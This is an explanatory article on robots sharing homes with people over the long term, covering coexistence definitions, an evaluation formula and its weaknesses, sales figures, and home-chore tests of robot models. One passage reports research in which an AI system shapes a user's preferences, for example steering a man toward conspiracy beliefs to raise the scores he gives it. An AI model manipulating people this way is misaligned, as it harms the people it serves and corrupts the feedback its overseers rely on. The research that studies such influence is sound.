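# Robots living alongside people in everyday places over the long term

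## What does it mean for a robot to coexist with people?

Human–robot coexistence means that people and robots share a place over time. It was rare for most of the history of robotics. The typical robot is a factory arm, which may spend its whole working life a few metres from people without interacting with them. About five million factory robots are now at work, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Robots are now also appearing in homes and care facilities, on pavements and on roads. Unlike in a factory, furniture gets moved, strangers come and go, and people have not been trained to be around robots.

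An invented household illustrates the difference. A woman of 78 lives alone in a flat with a home robot that has cameras and two arms. It fetches things, clears the table and loads the dishwasher. A paid carer comes on weekday mornings, and a four-year-old grandchild visits at weekends. A dog joined the household some months after the robot. Only the woman chose to have the robot. The carer and the child are bystanders, meaning people near a robot who neither own it nor chose to deal with it.

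### The basic terms

An *embodied agent* is an AI system that senses and acts on the physical world through a body. The home robot and the driverless taxi that takes the woman to the clinic are embodied agents, but the chatbot on her phone is not. *Humans Co-exist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents* (Kuehn, La Delfa and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, adopts a definition that stresses "sensorimotor coupling". Roughly, this means that what the agent senses depends on how it moves, and vice versa.

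A robot's *policy* is the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does next. If a cup appears slightly to the left of the gripper, the policy outputs a small movement to the left, then takes in a new image and repeats the process, many times a second. Much current work uses a kind of policy called a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. When the woman asks for the blue mug, a single network finds the mug in the camera image and produces the arm's path towards it.

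Engineers train these models on recorded examples, often of a person steering a robot through the task. At first, the examples don't include the home where the robot will work. A robot performs a task *zero-shot* when it had no training data for the place or the objects, as when it opens a drawer in a new owner's flat on the day of delivery. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026), a technical report from a robot maker, calls the zero-shot abilities of recent models promising for simple jobs such as picking up common objects and opening drawers, though that description doesn't specify how often the robots succeed.

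*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a robot was trained on and those it encounters. For example, the training recordings may all show well-lit kitchens, while the robot works in a dim one with a lamp glaring off the kettle. The difference can grow during a task. Experts who record demonstrations mostly succeed, so the recordings rarely include a recovery from a failed grasp, as the Astribot Team point out. If the gripper knocks over a cup, the robot faces a scene with little or nothing like it in the training data. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which makes the scene even less like those it was trained on.

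One remedy is *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. If a robot stalls in front of a dishwasher, for example, a remote operator can take over its arms. This is more common than promotional films suggest. Most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a human teleoperator, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

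### A factory cell and a flat

In a factory, engineers build the place around the robot. They bolt the arm to the floor, arrange for each part to arrive at the same spot in the same orientation, and surround everything with a fence whose gate cuts the power when somebody opens it. People who work nearby get training. This enclosure is called a *cell*, and its great advantage is that the engineers can write down nearly everything the robot will ever meet. The International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot, which IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) reproduces, fits this setting. It describes an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes" and doesn't mention people. They appear only in the definition of a service robot, which "performs useful tasks for humans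 or equipment".

A flat is an *open environment*, a place whose layout, objects, people and events nobody can list in advance. Yano Research Institute's *フィジカルAI世界市場に関する調査を実施（2026年）* (2026), a summary of a Japanese market survey of AI-driven robots, describes the same kind of environment, where the position and shape of things and the state of the surroundings change. It also reports that the market as a whole is at the stage of trials and early sales, with buyers checking how robots perform on particular tasks or in restricted settings.

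Homes also differ from one another. Kuehn and colleagues contrast factories, which have purpose-built workbenches, with homes and offices, which each hold *situated knowledge*, meaning knowledge specific to one place and its people. In the example household, nobody uses the cup with the gold rim, because it was her husband's. A model trained on a million other kitchens would not have learned this. Some situated knowledge is hard to put into words, even for the people who have it. Kuehn and colleagues cite a 1992 study of paper record cards on hospital beds, in which Nygren and Henriksson found that doctors drew on the handwriting, wear and stray marks as well as the text, details that someone listing the card's uses would probably have left out.

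A complete specification of the flat, listing everything the robot should do and everything it may assume, would be very hard to write on the first day. Even if somebody managed it, the specification would then start to go out of date.

In the mildest case, the woman moves her armchair to the window, where the light is better for reading, and the robot's stored map still shows a clear path through the place where she now sits. A robot that rebuilds its map as it drives will correct this within a minute or so. But a tidying robot may also have a rule about where chairs go, and then it will push the armchair back every evening until someone corrects the rule.

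The dog is harder for the robot to deal with, because it brings new rules as well as a new obstacle. The robot has to leave the dog's bowl on the floor instead of clearing it away as a dirty dish. It can no longer leave the front door open while it carries out the rubbish, and a plate of chocolate biscuits on the low table, harmless last month, can now poison the dog. The robot cannot infer these rules just from detecting a dog. A general model may well contain the fact that chocolate is bad for dogs, but the robot still has to apply that fact to a tidying routine it has repeated a hundred times without trouble.

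Other changes come and go. A bread knife near the edge of a worktop can be unremarkable on Tuesday but dangerous on Saturday, when a four-year-old is in the room.

The hardest change is in the woman herself, who becomes frail over a year while every object around her stays where it was. In spring the robot helps her by handing her a full cup of tea at arm's length. By autumn her grip is weaker, and the same movement, carried out just as accurately, may scald her. The danger grows gradually, so there is no obvious day on which to revise the specification. It is also unclear what the revision should be. The robot could carry everything to her chair, but walking to the kitchen may be most of the exercise she gets, and she, the carer and her doctor might well disagree about whether it should.

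Somebody who noticed these events could update the specification after each one. A robot whose abilities were fixed at one point in time does not do this by itself, and Kuehn and colleagues call such machines *stagnant*. They claim that even an agent that suits its surroundings perfectly on arrival will come to suit them less well, because the people keep changing. This seems right for the flat. How soon the mismatch becomes a problem must vary a good deal with the task, and a robot that only washes the floor could probably work for years before it did.

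Even a low error rate matters when a robot moves thousands of times a day. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out that a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. In a factory cell, engineers can find the causes one by one, since the movements are always the same. In a flat, most of the 100 mistakes would be trivial, such as a cup set down crooked, but which ones are trivial depends on who is in the room.

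### Two senses of "coexistence"

In industrial robotics, *coexistence* usually means that a person and a robot are in the same space without sharing a task. In *cooperation*, they share a job but take turns or do separate parts of it. In *collaboration*, they work on the same object at the same time, and may touch each other as a planned part of the work. Authors draw these lines in somewhat different places. At home, a robot coexists with a woman when it loads the dishwasher while she reads. They cooperate when it brings the washed lettuce and she makes the salad, and they collaborate when they fold a bedsheet together, each holding two corners.

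Robots built for such work, called collaborative robots, have existed for years. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Global shipments of robots that support industry will reach 680,000 units* (2024) defines one as a robot that interacts directly with humans "in a defined collaborative workspace". "Defined" means that somebody has decided where the shared zone begins and what happens inside it, and has told the workers. In the flat, by contrast, people and the robot share the whole space.

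The industrial sense describes a single moment, so one can more or less tell from a photograph whether a person and a robot coexist. The other sense describes a relationship that lasts and changes both sides. For Kuehn and colleagues, an embodied agent coexists only if it "sustains meaningful and reciprocal interactions with humans and their environment over time". They also express this condition mathematically. *Reciprocal* is the demanding part, because the robot and the woman must each change because of the other. On this definition, a machine could pass through the flat every day for ten years, never bump into anyone, and still not coexist with her. Kuehn and colleagues say that present robots merely *exist* among people.

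The Astribot Team also write about long-term coexistence, but they start with the more practical matter of memory. They argue that a lasting assistant needs more than a capable policy. In their system, PHILIA, a layer of assistant software keeps the user's preferences, the names of places and the history of past tasks, while separate software on each robot handles cameras, navigation and movement. The woman could tell such an assistant once about the gold-rimmed cup, and it would keep the instruction even if the grasping policy or the whole robot were replaced. That covers a good part of what a household would want, but less than Kuehn and colleagues ask for, since remembering a preference is only one way of being changed by somebody. Their report also presents the company's own product, with demonstrations of jobs such as packing a backpack and lifting out a rubbish bag, so its picture of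 coexistence is best read as a design goal.

Kuehn and colleagues insist on reciprocity because they argue that when a rigid machine and adaptable people share a place, the people do the adapting, and that with enough such machines everybody's habits converge on whatever suits the machine. They call this *steamrolling*. Clearing cables off the floor for a robot vacuum cleaner is a mild case. Their evidence, however, comes from text. They cite Geng and Trotta's estimate that 35% of computer science abstracts now have the style of a language model. Extending this to robots in households is an extrapolation. It is also not obvious that people are worse off whenever they adapt. Households rearranged their week around the washing machine, and few would want the old arrangement back. The worry is more serious for people who cannot easily adapt, such as a woman of 78 who is becoming frail.

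Both senses are useful but easy to confuse. "Coexistence" on its own is best used to mean sharing a place over time. Reciprocal coexistence is a stricter version that a given robot may or may not achieve.

### Which robots already live among people

In the plain sense, coexistence is already ordinary, and most of it involves small domestic machines. IFR counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, up 37% on the year before. These are mainly mass-market household machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners. It also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold. Nearly half of those, 117,500, move goods, which includes making deliveries. The next largest group guides visitors or provides information in public places, followed by floor cleaners. These figures cover one year's sales by a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry, so they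 give little indication of how many robots are in use.

The more ambitious types of robot are fewer or less mature. In November 2026, Rachman and colleagues described self-driving taxis as already operating in big cities, medical assistants and companions for lonely people as early attempts, and the humanoids that might tidy a home as prototypes. IFR put worldwide sales of full-size humanoids, those taller than 140 centimetres, at about 7,000 in 2025, or about one for every 4,900 consumer robots.

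Humanoids nevertheless get most of the attention. Rachman and colleagues give about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, a thirty-threefold rise in two years. They link the projection to a press release by Yano Research Institute, so it is one firm's forecast. Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and expected more than 50,000 for the full year (*Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). By the end of September, its total had passed 38,000, with over 16,000 of those in the third quarter, as Infox.ru reported in *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Reaching 82,000 would require about 44,000 more shipments in the last quarter, nearly three times as many as in the third, so on Counterpoint's figures the forecast looks much too high.

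On other figures it does not. TechNode (2026) reported a rival count of about 19,100 for the same half-year, with 60,000 projected for the full year. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites these figures alongside a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese vendors alone shipped more than 30,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, China Economic Net, 2026) quotes the head of an industry body who gives a figure above 40,000, and at that pace 82,000 would be about right. Both this official and TechNode put China's share of the world total at about 97%, though their totals differ by a factor of two.

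Some of the spread must come from what people count as a humanoid, and whether they count machines made, shipped or sold. IFR's 7,000 leaves out shorter robots and those for research or entertainment. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* reports more than 20,000 produced in the same year. In its November survey, Yano expects only about 100,000 AI-driven robots in 2026 across all seven kinds it covers, including drones and factory arms, so either four in five of those are humanoids or the firm does not class every humanoid as AI-driven. The lowest forecast may have the wrong year. I-Connect007 reports that the analysts Berg Insight estimate 16,000 humanoids in 2026, rising by 63.7% a year to 26 million in 2040. Growth at that rate would take fifteen years, not fourteen, which suggests that the 16,000 belongs to 2025.

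Where these humanoids are used matters more for coexistence than how many there are. Interact Analysis found that the vast majority of those produced in 2025 went to uses such as research and data collection, and that real-world use grew by just 10% while production grew tenfold. According to TechNode, industrial and commercial uses took more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. A humanoid in a private flat, like the one in the example household, is still rare.

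## How could one tell that coexistence is succeeding?

Sales figures don't show how well people live with robots, and the word "coexistence" doesn't imply a particular measure. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* uses the term in its title, but its measurements concern 483 sentences that people might say to an assistant. The Astribot Team tested whether the software recognised which sentences were meant for a robot and which of the robot's skills each one called for. The most capable language models chose the right skill for 89 to 94% of the robot requests. That result is useful, but a robot could perform as well and still be returned by its owner after three weeks.

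Kuehn and colleagues propose a more direct method, a formula that compares life with the robot to life without it. They developed it from their argument about what is wrong with current robots.

### Why a capable robot could still fail

Part of that argument is that robots are *stagnant*, with abilities that date from their training. The other part is that they are *generic*, which Kuehn and colleagues distinguish from general. General knowledge, such as the fact that a tilted cup spills, holds nearly everywhere, while generic knowledge is applied everywhere whether or not it fits. For example, a robot might have learned that a half-full glass left out overnight is ready for the dishwasher. That is true in most homes, but the 78-year-old woman keeps the glass by her bed for her morning pills.

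If the robot cannot learn this, she will probably start hiding the glass in a drawer. When thousands of owners do the same, the result is steamrolling. The robots may also get worse, because companies train new models on recordings of what people and machines do. Kuehn and colleagues cite research by Shumailov and others (2024) in which models trained on their own output deteriorated quickly, and they expect a similar narrowing in robots. They have no measurements from homes, and the size of the effect would depend on how much future training data comes from homes that have already adapted.

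### The definition in symbols

Kuehn and colleagues describe a household as a system $S=\{A,H,E\}$, made up of an agent (the robot), a human and an environment (the flat). Each has a state that changes over time. An interaction is *unilateral*, written $X \to Y$, if X affects what Y becomes but Y has no effect on what X becomes:

$$Y_{t+1}=f_Y(Y_t,X_t,y_t,x_t), \qquad X_{t+1}=f_X(X_t,x_t)$$

The small letters stand for actions, and the functions $f$ are the rules of change, which nobody knows exactly and which may themselves change. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner has a fixed timetable, the woman learns to lift her feet at ten o'clock, but the robot is the same the next day. In a *reciprocal* interaction, $X \leftrightarrow Y$, the second equation also contains Y: $X_{t+1}=f_X(X_t,Y_t,x_t,y_t)$. After she has lifted her feet for a week, the robot moves its round to the hour when she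 is out.

A *quality function*, $Q_O(t)$, gives the quality of the whole arrangement at time $t$ as an observer $O$ sees it. This is separate from how well the robot does its job, since a robot may finish every chore and still irritate its owner all day. Kuehn and colleagues don't fix what goes into $Q$ because, they argue, it depends on the household.

A robot then coexists if it keeps up reciprocal interactions and meets a condition that, in simplified notation, looks like this:

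$$Q_O^{\text{with robot}}(t)\ \geq\ Q_O^{\text{without robot}}(t)\qquad\text{for every observer } O \text{ and every } t>T_S$$

Coexistence succeeds if, after some time $T_S$, every observer always rates the household at least as highly with the robot as without it. The comparison is between a household where the robot, the person and the flat all shape one another and one where only the person and the flat do.

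The observers are the user and the robot itself. It is unclear what it would mean for a robot to rate a flat, let alone one it never entered. A technical measure, such as the share of requests completed, is undefined when there is no robot. In practice, the test has to rely on the user's rating. A tie between the flat with the robot and the flat without it also counts as a pass, although Kuehn and colleagues describe a stronger condition in their text, that the agent benefits the system more than its removal would.

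They add two properties that a coexisting robot should have. One is that it should be *situated*, meaning that it draws on what is particular to its own household. Formally, quality must be higher when the robot is in its own home than when it is in a different home with a different person. Suppose the woman lends her robot to a neighbour after a year, and the score is 6.5 in her flat and 5 in the neighbour's. The robot would count as situated, but the neighbour may just be a harsher judge, since each household has its own quality function. A cleaner test would be to put a new robot of the same model in the woman's flat and see how much worse it did.

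The robot should also be *mutable*, which means that it keeps adapting and also influences those around it. The objection in the text is to rigid machines that force people to change. In the formula, however, the arrow in the inferior arrangement runs from the person and the home to the robot, which describes a robot that adapts to people who don't adapt to it. Taken literally, the formula implies that a robot that learned everything about the woman and changed nothing in her life would produce a worse household than one that also changed her habits. That could be true of a robot that coaxes her into doing her exercises, but it seems doubtful for one that loads the dishwasher.

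### The household in numbers

Suppose the woman rates life in her flat from 0 to 10 each month. Without the robot, her rating would be 6. With it, her rating is 5 for the first four months, because the robot puts things in the wrong cupboards and wakes her from her naps. Then the robot learns her routines, and her rating settles at 6.5.

| Period | With the robot | Without it | Running gain or loss at the end |
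|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–4 | 5 | 6 | −4 |
| Months 5–12 | 6.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Months 13–24 | 6.5 | 6 | +6 |

If $T_S$ is the end of month four, the robot meets the condition on her rating. Kuehn and colleagues deliberately allow for the bad start, arguing in an appendix that quality should not rise steadily because a robot has to try out behaviour that may help only later. That is reasonable, and most people would be as patient with a new flatmate or a puppy.

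The last column isn't part of their definition, though the woman would probably consider it in her decision. She is one point worse off in each of the first four months and half a point better off in each month after that, so she breaks even after a year. If she moved into a care home at the end of month ten, which is a real possibility at 78, the robot would have left her slightly worse off overall, by the equivalent of one point for one month.

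### Where the definition gives way

The formula does not limit how late $T_S$ may be or how bad things may get before it. A robot that held her score at 2 for three years and at 6.01 forever after would pass, even though she would need 1,200 years to make up the loss. Nor can any run of bad months prove failure, because the manufacturer can always reply that $T_S$ has not arrived yet. Computer scientists call such a requirement a *liveness property*, which means that something good must happen eventually, so no finite record can violate it. However, if the household sets a deadline by agreeing before delivery that $T_S$ is six months, one bad month after that is enough to show a breach.

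Kuehn and colleagues could accept such a deadline, since they write that each system should have its own time horizon, "even if implicitly". They also allow the horizon to change over time, but it would have to be fixed for the test to mean anything. A deadline alone would still make the test too strict, because a robot that broke down for one month in its third year would fail. An average over an agreed period seems more sensible, together with a minimum score for the early months, because a scald that healed by month four would not lower her later scores the way a broken hip in month two would.

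The figure of 6 for life without the robot is a bigger difficulty, because nobody can observe her life with and without the robot in the same month. Her score before delivery is a poor substitute, because she is becoming frail. If her score fell to 5 over a year with the robot but would have fallen to 4 without it, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly show a failure, when the definition gives a success. Researchers could instead give robots to a randomly chosen half of a large group of households and make the other half wait a year. That would show the average effect, but not whether this robot is good for this woman.

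She could also send the robot away for a month and see how she gets on, but removing a robot is different from never having had one. Suppose a year of being served has left her too weak to carry a tray. She scores 5.5 with the robot, would drop to 4 if it left, and would be at 6 if it had never come. The robot looks indispensable when compared with removal, but it has done harm when compared with never having had it, which is the comparison the formula specifies. Kuehn and colleagues treat the two comparisons as the same, and a manufacturer would have good reason to prefer removal.

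The robot may also change the standard by which a person judges it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for AI systems in general, using a mathematical model in which a person's preferences can change and the system can influence them. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would score the first one at −100, but once it has made him a believer, he scores each further one at +100. A system that maximises the scores he gives at each step will convert him if it has more than two steps, because the later gains then exceed the initial loss.

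Judging by the original preferences avoids this but creates another problem. If Bob was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him one. Similarly, the woman in the flat may hate the idea of a machine helping her to dress on the day the robot is delivered. A robot judged by that preference could still be refusing to help two years later, when she needs and wants it to. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They found that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that in many situations the best action is to do nothing.

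This objection applies to Kuehn and colleagues because they let $Q$ change over time in an appendix. They admit that coexistence brings a risk of manipulation in both directions, and they want agents that can recognise harmful behaviour. But they don't offer a way to tell a woman who has come to enjoy being waited on from one whom the robot has trained to expect nothing else. The household could at least write down what she wanted at the start and have someone who knows her compare it with what she wants a year later. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason, since people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

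The formula does not count the carer, the grandchild or the dog as observers. Kuehn and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a single user and a *closed* system, one that nothing outside affects, and they say that one can add more people without changing the definition. But somebody still has to decide how to combine the ratings. Suppose the robot raises the woman's score from 6 to 7.5 and lowers the carer's from 7 to 6, because it gets in her way and films her at work. If every observer must be at least as well off as before, the robot fails. If the average counts, the robot passes, because the average rises from 6.5 to 6.75. The first rule would let a visitor veto a robot in somebody else's home, and the second lets the woman's gain outweigh the carer's loss. A reasonable compromise might be to let the woman's view decide, provided the robot does not make any bystander less safe or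 take away their privacy. A four-year-old and a dog cannot fill in a questionnaire, so other people would have to judge for them.

One response to all this is to split the score into parts. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, does so for AI in society at large:

$$J=\alpha S+\beta U+\gamma R+\delta D-\lambda C$$

Here $S$ is safety, $U$ is usefulness to both sides, $R$ is reversibility, $D$ is the AI's freedom to develop, $C$ is conflict, and the Greek letters are weights. Counting reversibility separately is an improvement, because it could show the woman's lost strength even while she was content. The weights are a weak point, since a large enough $U$ can offset a fall in $S$. In Chakraborty's simulations, a "coexistence index" reached 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much. These results are illustrations, with parameters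 that don't come from any real society. The index also counts a highly developed AI as part of success, so strict control scores badly partly because of how the index is defined.

### Fitting the robot to the person, or the home to the robot

Much of the trouble comes from asking people and robots to change each other. The usual approach is instead to ask only the robot to change. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Alignment Between Agents, Humans, and Environment*, argue that an agent should align with a person's intentions, with the way its surroundings behave, and with its own limits of time and money. The person already has goals, some of them hidden, which the agent has to infer. *SIL* (2025), which proposes a method for mutual adaptation, criticises current language-based robot systems because mostly only the agent adapts, and it adapts to a fixed model of the human.

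This approach is attractive largely because one can measure success. Yang and colleagues tested software agents in a simulated web shop with ten invented shoppers, each with a preference that the agent had to work out from earlier purchases. They compared each agent's score when the hidden preferences counted with its score when they did not. The gap was 6.7% for their own agent, which kept a structured memory of past tasks, and between 11.7% and 22.5% for four others. But a smaller gap did not always mean more completed tasks. Their agent fully succeeded in only 9.6% of tasks, while the agent with the largest gap did so in 13.8%.

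The researchers could calculate these gaps because they had written the hidden preferences themselves. Nobody has such a record for the woman in the flat. Kuehn and colleagues object that some of the preferences may not even exist yet, because people form their goals partly through dealing with the agent. Each side is right about some preferences. The woman's wish that nobody use her late husband's cup existed long before the robot came, so the robot only has to learn it. But she may not know whether she wants the robot to hand her tea to her or leave it on the table until it has done both for a few weeks. Yang and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect agents to go on aligning over a lifetime of interaction, and that may well be enough for fetching and tidying.

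The opposite course is to adapt the home to the robot, which is normal in factories and can be very cheap in a flat. The woman could lock the precious cup in a cabinet so that no robot would need to learn about it. Installers already do some of this work. In the Astribot Team's system, an operator leads the robot round the site, marks the places it needs to know and sets up a fixed calibration point. The operator has to drive the robot back to that point whenever the navigation software restarts, which is tolerable in a company's demonstration space but would be less so for a woman of 78 after a power cut.

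Kuehn and colleagues don't oppose adapting the home to the robot, though it resembles steamrolling on a small scale. They imagine a tidying robot that keeps misidentifying objects because the room is dim. In industry a technician would retrain it with new pictures, but at home it could ask the owner to turn on the light, and learn that light helps. They also suggest letting people position the beacons that a robot navigates by, because doing so would teach them what the robot can and cannot do. Such changes seem to differ from steamrolling if the person understands them, chooses them and can easily undo them. Turning on a lamp easily meets these conditions, but eating supper an hour earlier every day to suit a charging schedule probably doesn't.

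### Design and perception as a loop

A third alternative is to look at how people understand the robot. In *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence*, Bai, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe coexistence as a loop. People's needs become requirements, designers turn the requirements into a robot, people interpret what the robot does and discuss it with others, and these discussions change what they need. Success is then judged by whether people's understanding keeps feeding into the design, rather than by a final score.

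The evidence comes from healthcare. In the first stage of *Towards Considerate Embodied AI*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2026) brought together 22 health workers, engineers, artists and residents of care facilities for three hours a week over 14 weeks. The participants designed robots for an emergency department, a sleep clinic and a long-term rehabilitation centre, moving from storyboards to cardboard models, then full-size prototypes. Many problems, such as a drawer too low to reach comfortably, appeared only once they had a physical model to stand next to. After watching a robot map a tidy laboratory, one participant asked what would happen if she moved the stools.

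Nine of the participants later gave interviews of about half an hour. Looking back, they rated how promising healthcare robots had seemed before and after the workshops, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five had become more positive, three had not changed and one had become less positive. She was a health worker and artist who had arrived "imagining robots doing everything", and her rating fell to 4 after she learned about the constraints. Any quality function based on satisfaction would record this as a loss, even though her rating fell because her judgement improved.

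From the interviews Bai and colleagues draw four ways in which people's interpretations differ:

- whether they see the robot as a set of parts or as one thing
- whether they rely on their own experience or on what they see and hear from others
- whether they think about single tasks or about society
- whether they judge the robot as it is now or as it may become

These differences would affect any score the woman gave. If the robot drops a plate, she may blame the gripper and take a point off for the week, or she may decide that the robot is unreliable and stop letting it near her tea, even though the robot's behaviour is the same in both cases.

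The study is weak evidence about coexistence. Its nine participants were volunteers who had stayed with a long project and cared enough to talk about it afterwards, and they had to recall their earlier opinions. Most importantly, they had designed robots but had not lived with any, so the interviews record only expectations. Field studies of people who have had a robot at home for months are a better guide to what happens once people live with robots.

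The framework takes bystanders more seriously than the formula does. Four of the nine said that hospitals should not impose robots on every patient, and one suggested asking each patient whether they were comfortable with robots and leaving out those who said no. A hospital can usually send those patients a nurse instead. Leaving someone out is harder in the flat, where the robot belongs to the woman, the carer has to work beside it, and there may be only one kitchen.

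## How well do robots work in homes they have never seen?

A robot has to be of some use in a home on the day it arrives, before it can adapt to the household. The most informative test of this so far comes from Figure, an American humanoid robot company. In September 2026 its chief executive announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing chores there "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026). The robots, running a model called Helix 2.5, fully completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%).

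### Thirty rented homes

Figure tested its model on three chores, with 140 attempts at each. It then made another 420 attempts with a version that had skipped *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on general data. 박정환 (2026) gives both sets of results in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a detailed Korean account of Figure's write-up.

| Chore | What counted as success | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
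|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the top of the bed, duvet spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%, or 9% in Figure's text) |

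"Zero-shot" here meant that the homes and objects were new to the model. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It also checked, first with an AI model and then by hand, that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in its training data for the three chores. Engineers had, however, *fine-tuned* the model for each chore, training it further on recordings of that chore made elsewhere. This produced three separate versions of the model, and the test gives no evidence that a version trained for one chore could do another.

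An attempt failed if a folded towel missed the basket or if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel. Before each attempt, people scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, or rumpled the towels and bedding, in no fixed pattern. The evaluation was also blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), which normally means that the people who score an attempt don't know which version of the model is running.

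All-or-nothing scoring makes a robot look worse at single movements than it is. If a robot has a 94% chance of putting away each toy, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, it will clear all 14 toys only about 40% of the time. Many of the failed attempts may have left just one or two toys on the floor. A parent would still find that robot useful, but a 78-year-old woman could trip over a toy left behind, so the strict score is probably the right one for her. If she asked for all three chores in one afternoon, the robot would complete them all about one time in six.

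The 30 homes were new to the robot, but they were not lived-in homes with residents going about their day. No people or pets interfered with its tasks, for example by taking a toy back out of the basket or lying on the duvet. Every toy went into the same basket, so the robot didn't need situated knowledge, such as which cup nobody may use. The visits were also short, with an average of 14 attempts per home, so they could not show whether the robot would still work after the furniture had moved and its joints had worn, or whether anybody would still want it in the house by then.

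Figure also ran the test itself and chose the chores. Independent tests are scarce partly because they are so expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that someone has to supply the robots and mess up the room again after every attempt. It also describes a public comparison in which some teams volunteered to assess robot policies but often did not finish their assigned evaluations.

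Others in the industry say Helix 2.5 does not generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Whether it does depends largely on what "generalise" means. The test is good evidence that a practised chore can carry over to a new home, but it provides no evidence about chores the robot has never practised.

### How a model prepares for an unknown home

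The usual method is to train on many kinds of data from many places, in the hope that the next home will resemble some mixture of them. *π0.5* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops models for robots, shows how much this variety matters. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings from the type of wheeled robot it was meant to control. It also included recordings from other types of robot, such as fixed arms in many other homes, along with spoken instructions and pictures with text from the web.

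They then asked the robot to put particular objects into a drawer, choosing kinds of objects that were missing from its robot data. It succeeded 94% of the time. Retraining the model without the web data lowered success to 74%. Leaving out data from other types of robot lowered it to 49%, and leaving out data from fixed arms in other homes lowered it to 31%. With familiar objects, the web data made almost no difference (83% with it, 82% without). This makes sense if web pictures mainly teach a model what things are, while recordings from robots teach it how to move them.

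The number of training homes mattered too. After training on data from about 100 environments, π0.5 did nearly as well in a new place as a model trained on data from that place. It still made frequent mistakes. Its scores measure single steps, for example by the share of objects that ended up where they belonged, so the 94% is not comparable with Helix 2.5's 56%, which counts only finished chores.

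Models of this kind also separate slow decisions from fast movements. When told to clean a bedroom, π0.5 first produces a short instruction in words, such as "pick up the pillow", then turns it into 50 joint commands that cover the next second. Figure's *Helix*, a 2025 predecessor of Helix 2.5, used separate networks for the two jobs. The slower one interpreted the scene and the request, and the faster one adjusted the robot's movements 200 times a second. The division is useful because working out that dirty clothes go in the laundry basket takes general knowledge but little speed, while keeping hold of a slipping towel takes fast adjustments but little general knowledge.

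Anthropic found that a robot policy did worse overall when a strong general-purpose language model supervised it in the slow role than when it worked alone. The strongest supervisors helped only with tasks that the policy could not do by itself. Anthropic also found that these models are getting better at recognising when a policy's next movement will fail.

The 2026 successor to π0.5 changes what the model receives along with the camera images. During training, engineers adjust the policy $\pi_\theta$ so that it gives a high probability to the actions in the recordings:

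$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},\,C_t)\right]$$

Here $a_{t:t+H}$ is a short sequence of upcoming actions, $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot has recently sensed, and $C_t$ is the context, which in most earlier models was just an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". This is a problem when the recordings vary in quality, because a model trained on both neat and clumsy folding under the same instruction learns something in between.

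In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) add more information to the model's context. They labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is in use, they always request quality 5 with no mistakes, so the model can learn from failures without imitating them. On a laundry task, adding lower-quality recordings improved the model when it had these labels but could make it worse when it didn't. The context can also include a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which can show where to grip a fridge door better than words can.

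In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, π0.7 was given sequences of three to six instructions and followed a much larger share of them than π0.5 had. Across all the experiments, its success rate on familiar tasks was often above 90%. For new tasks, and for familiar tasks on a type of robot that had never done them, the rate was between 60% and 80%. One such robot folded T-shirts with 80% success. Ten very experienced remote operators, who were also trying the task on that robot for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

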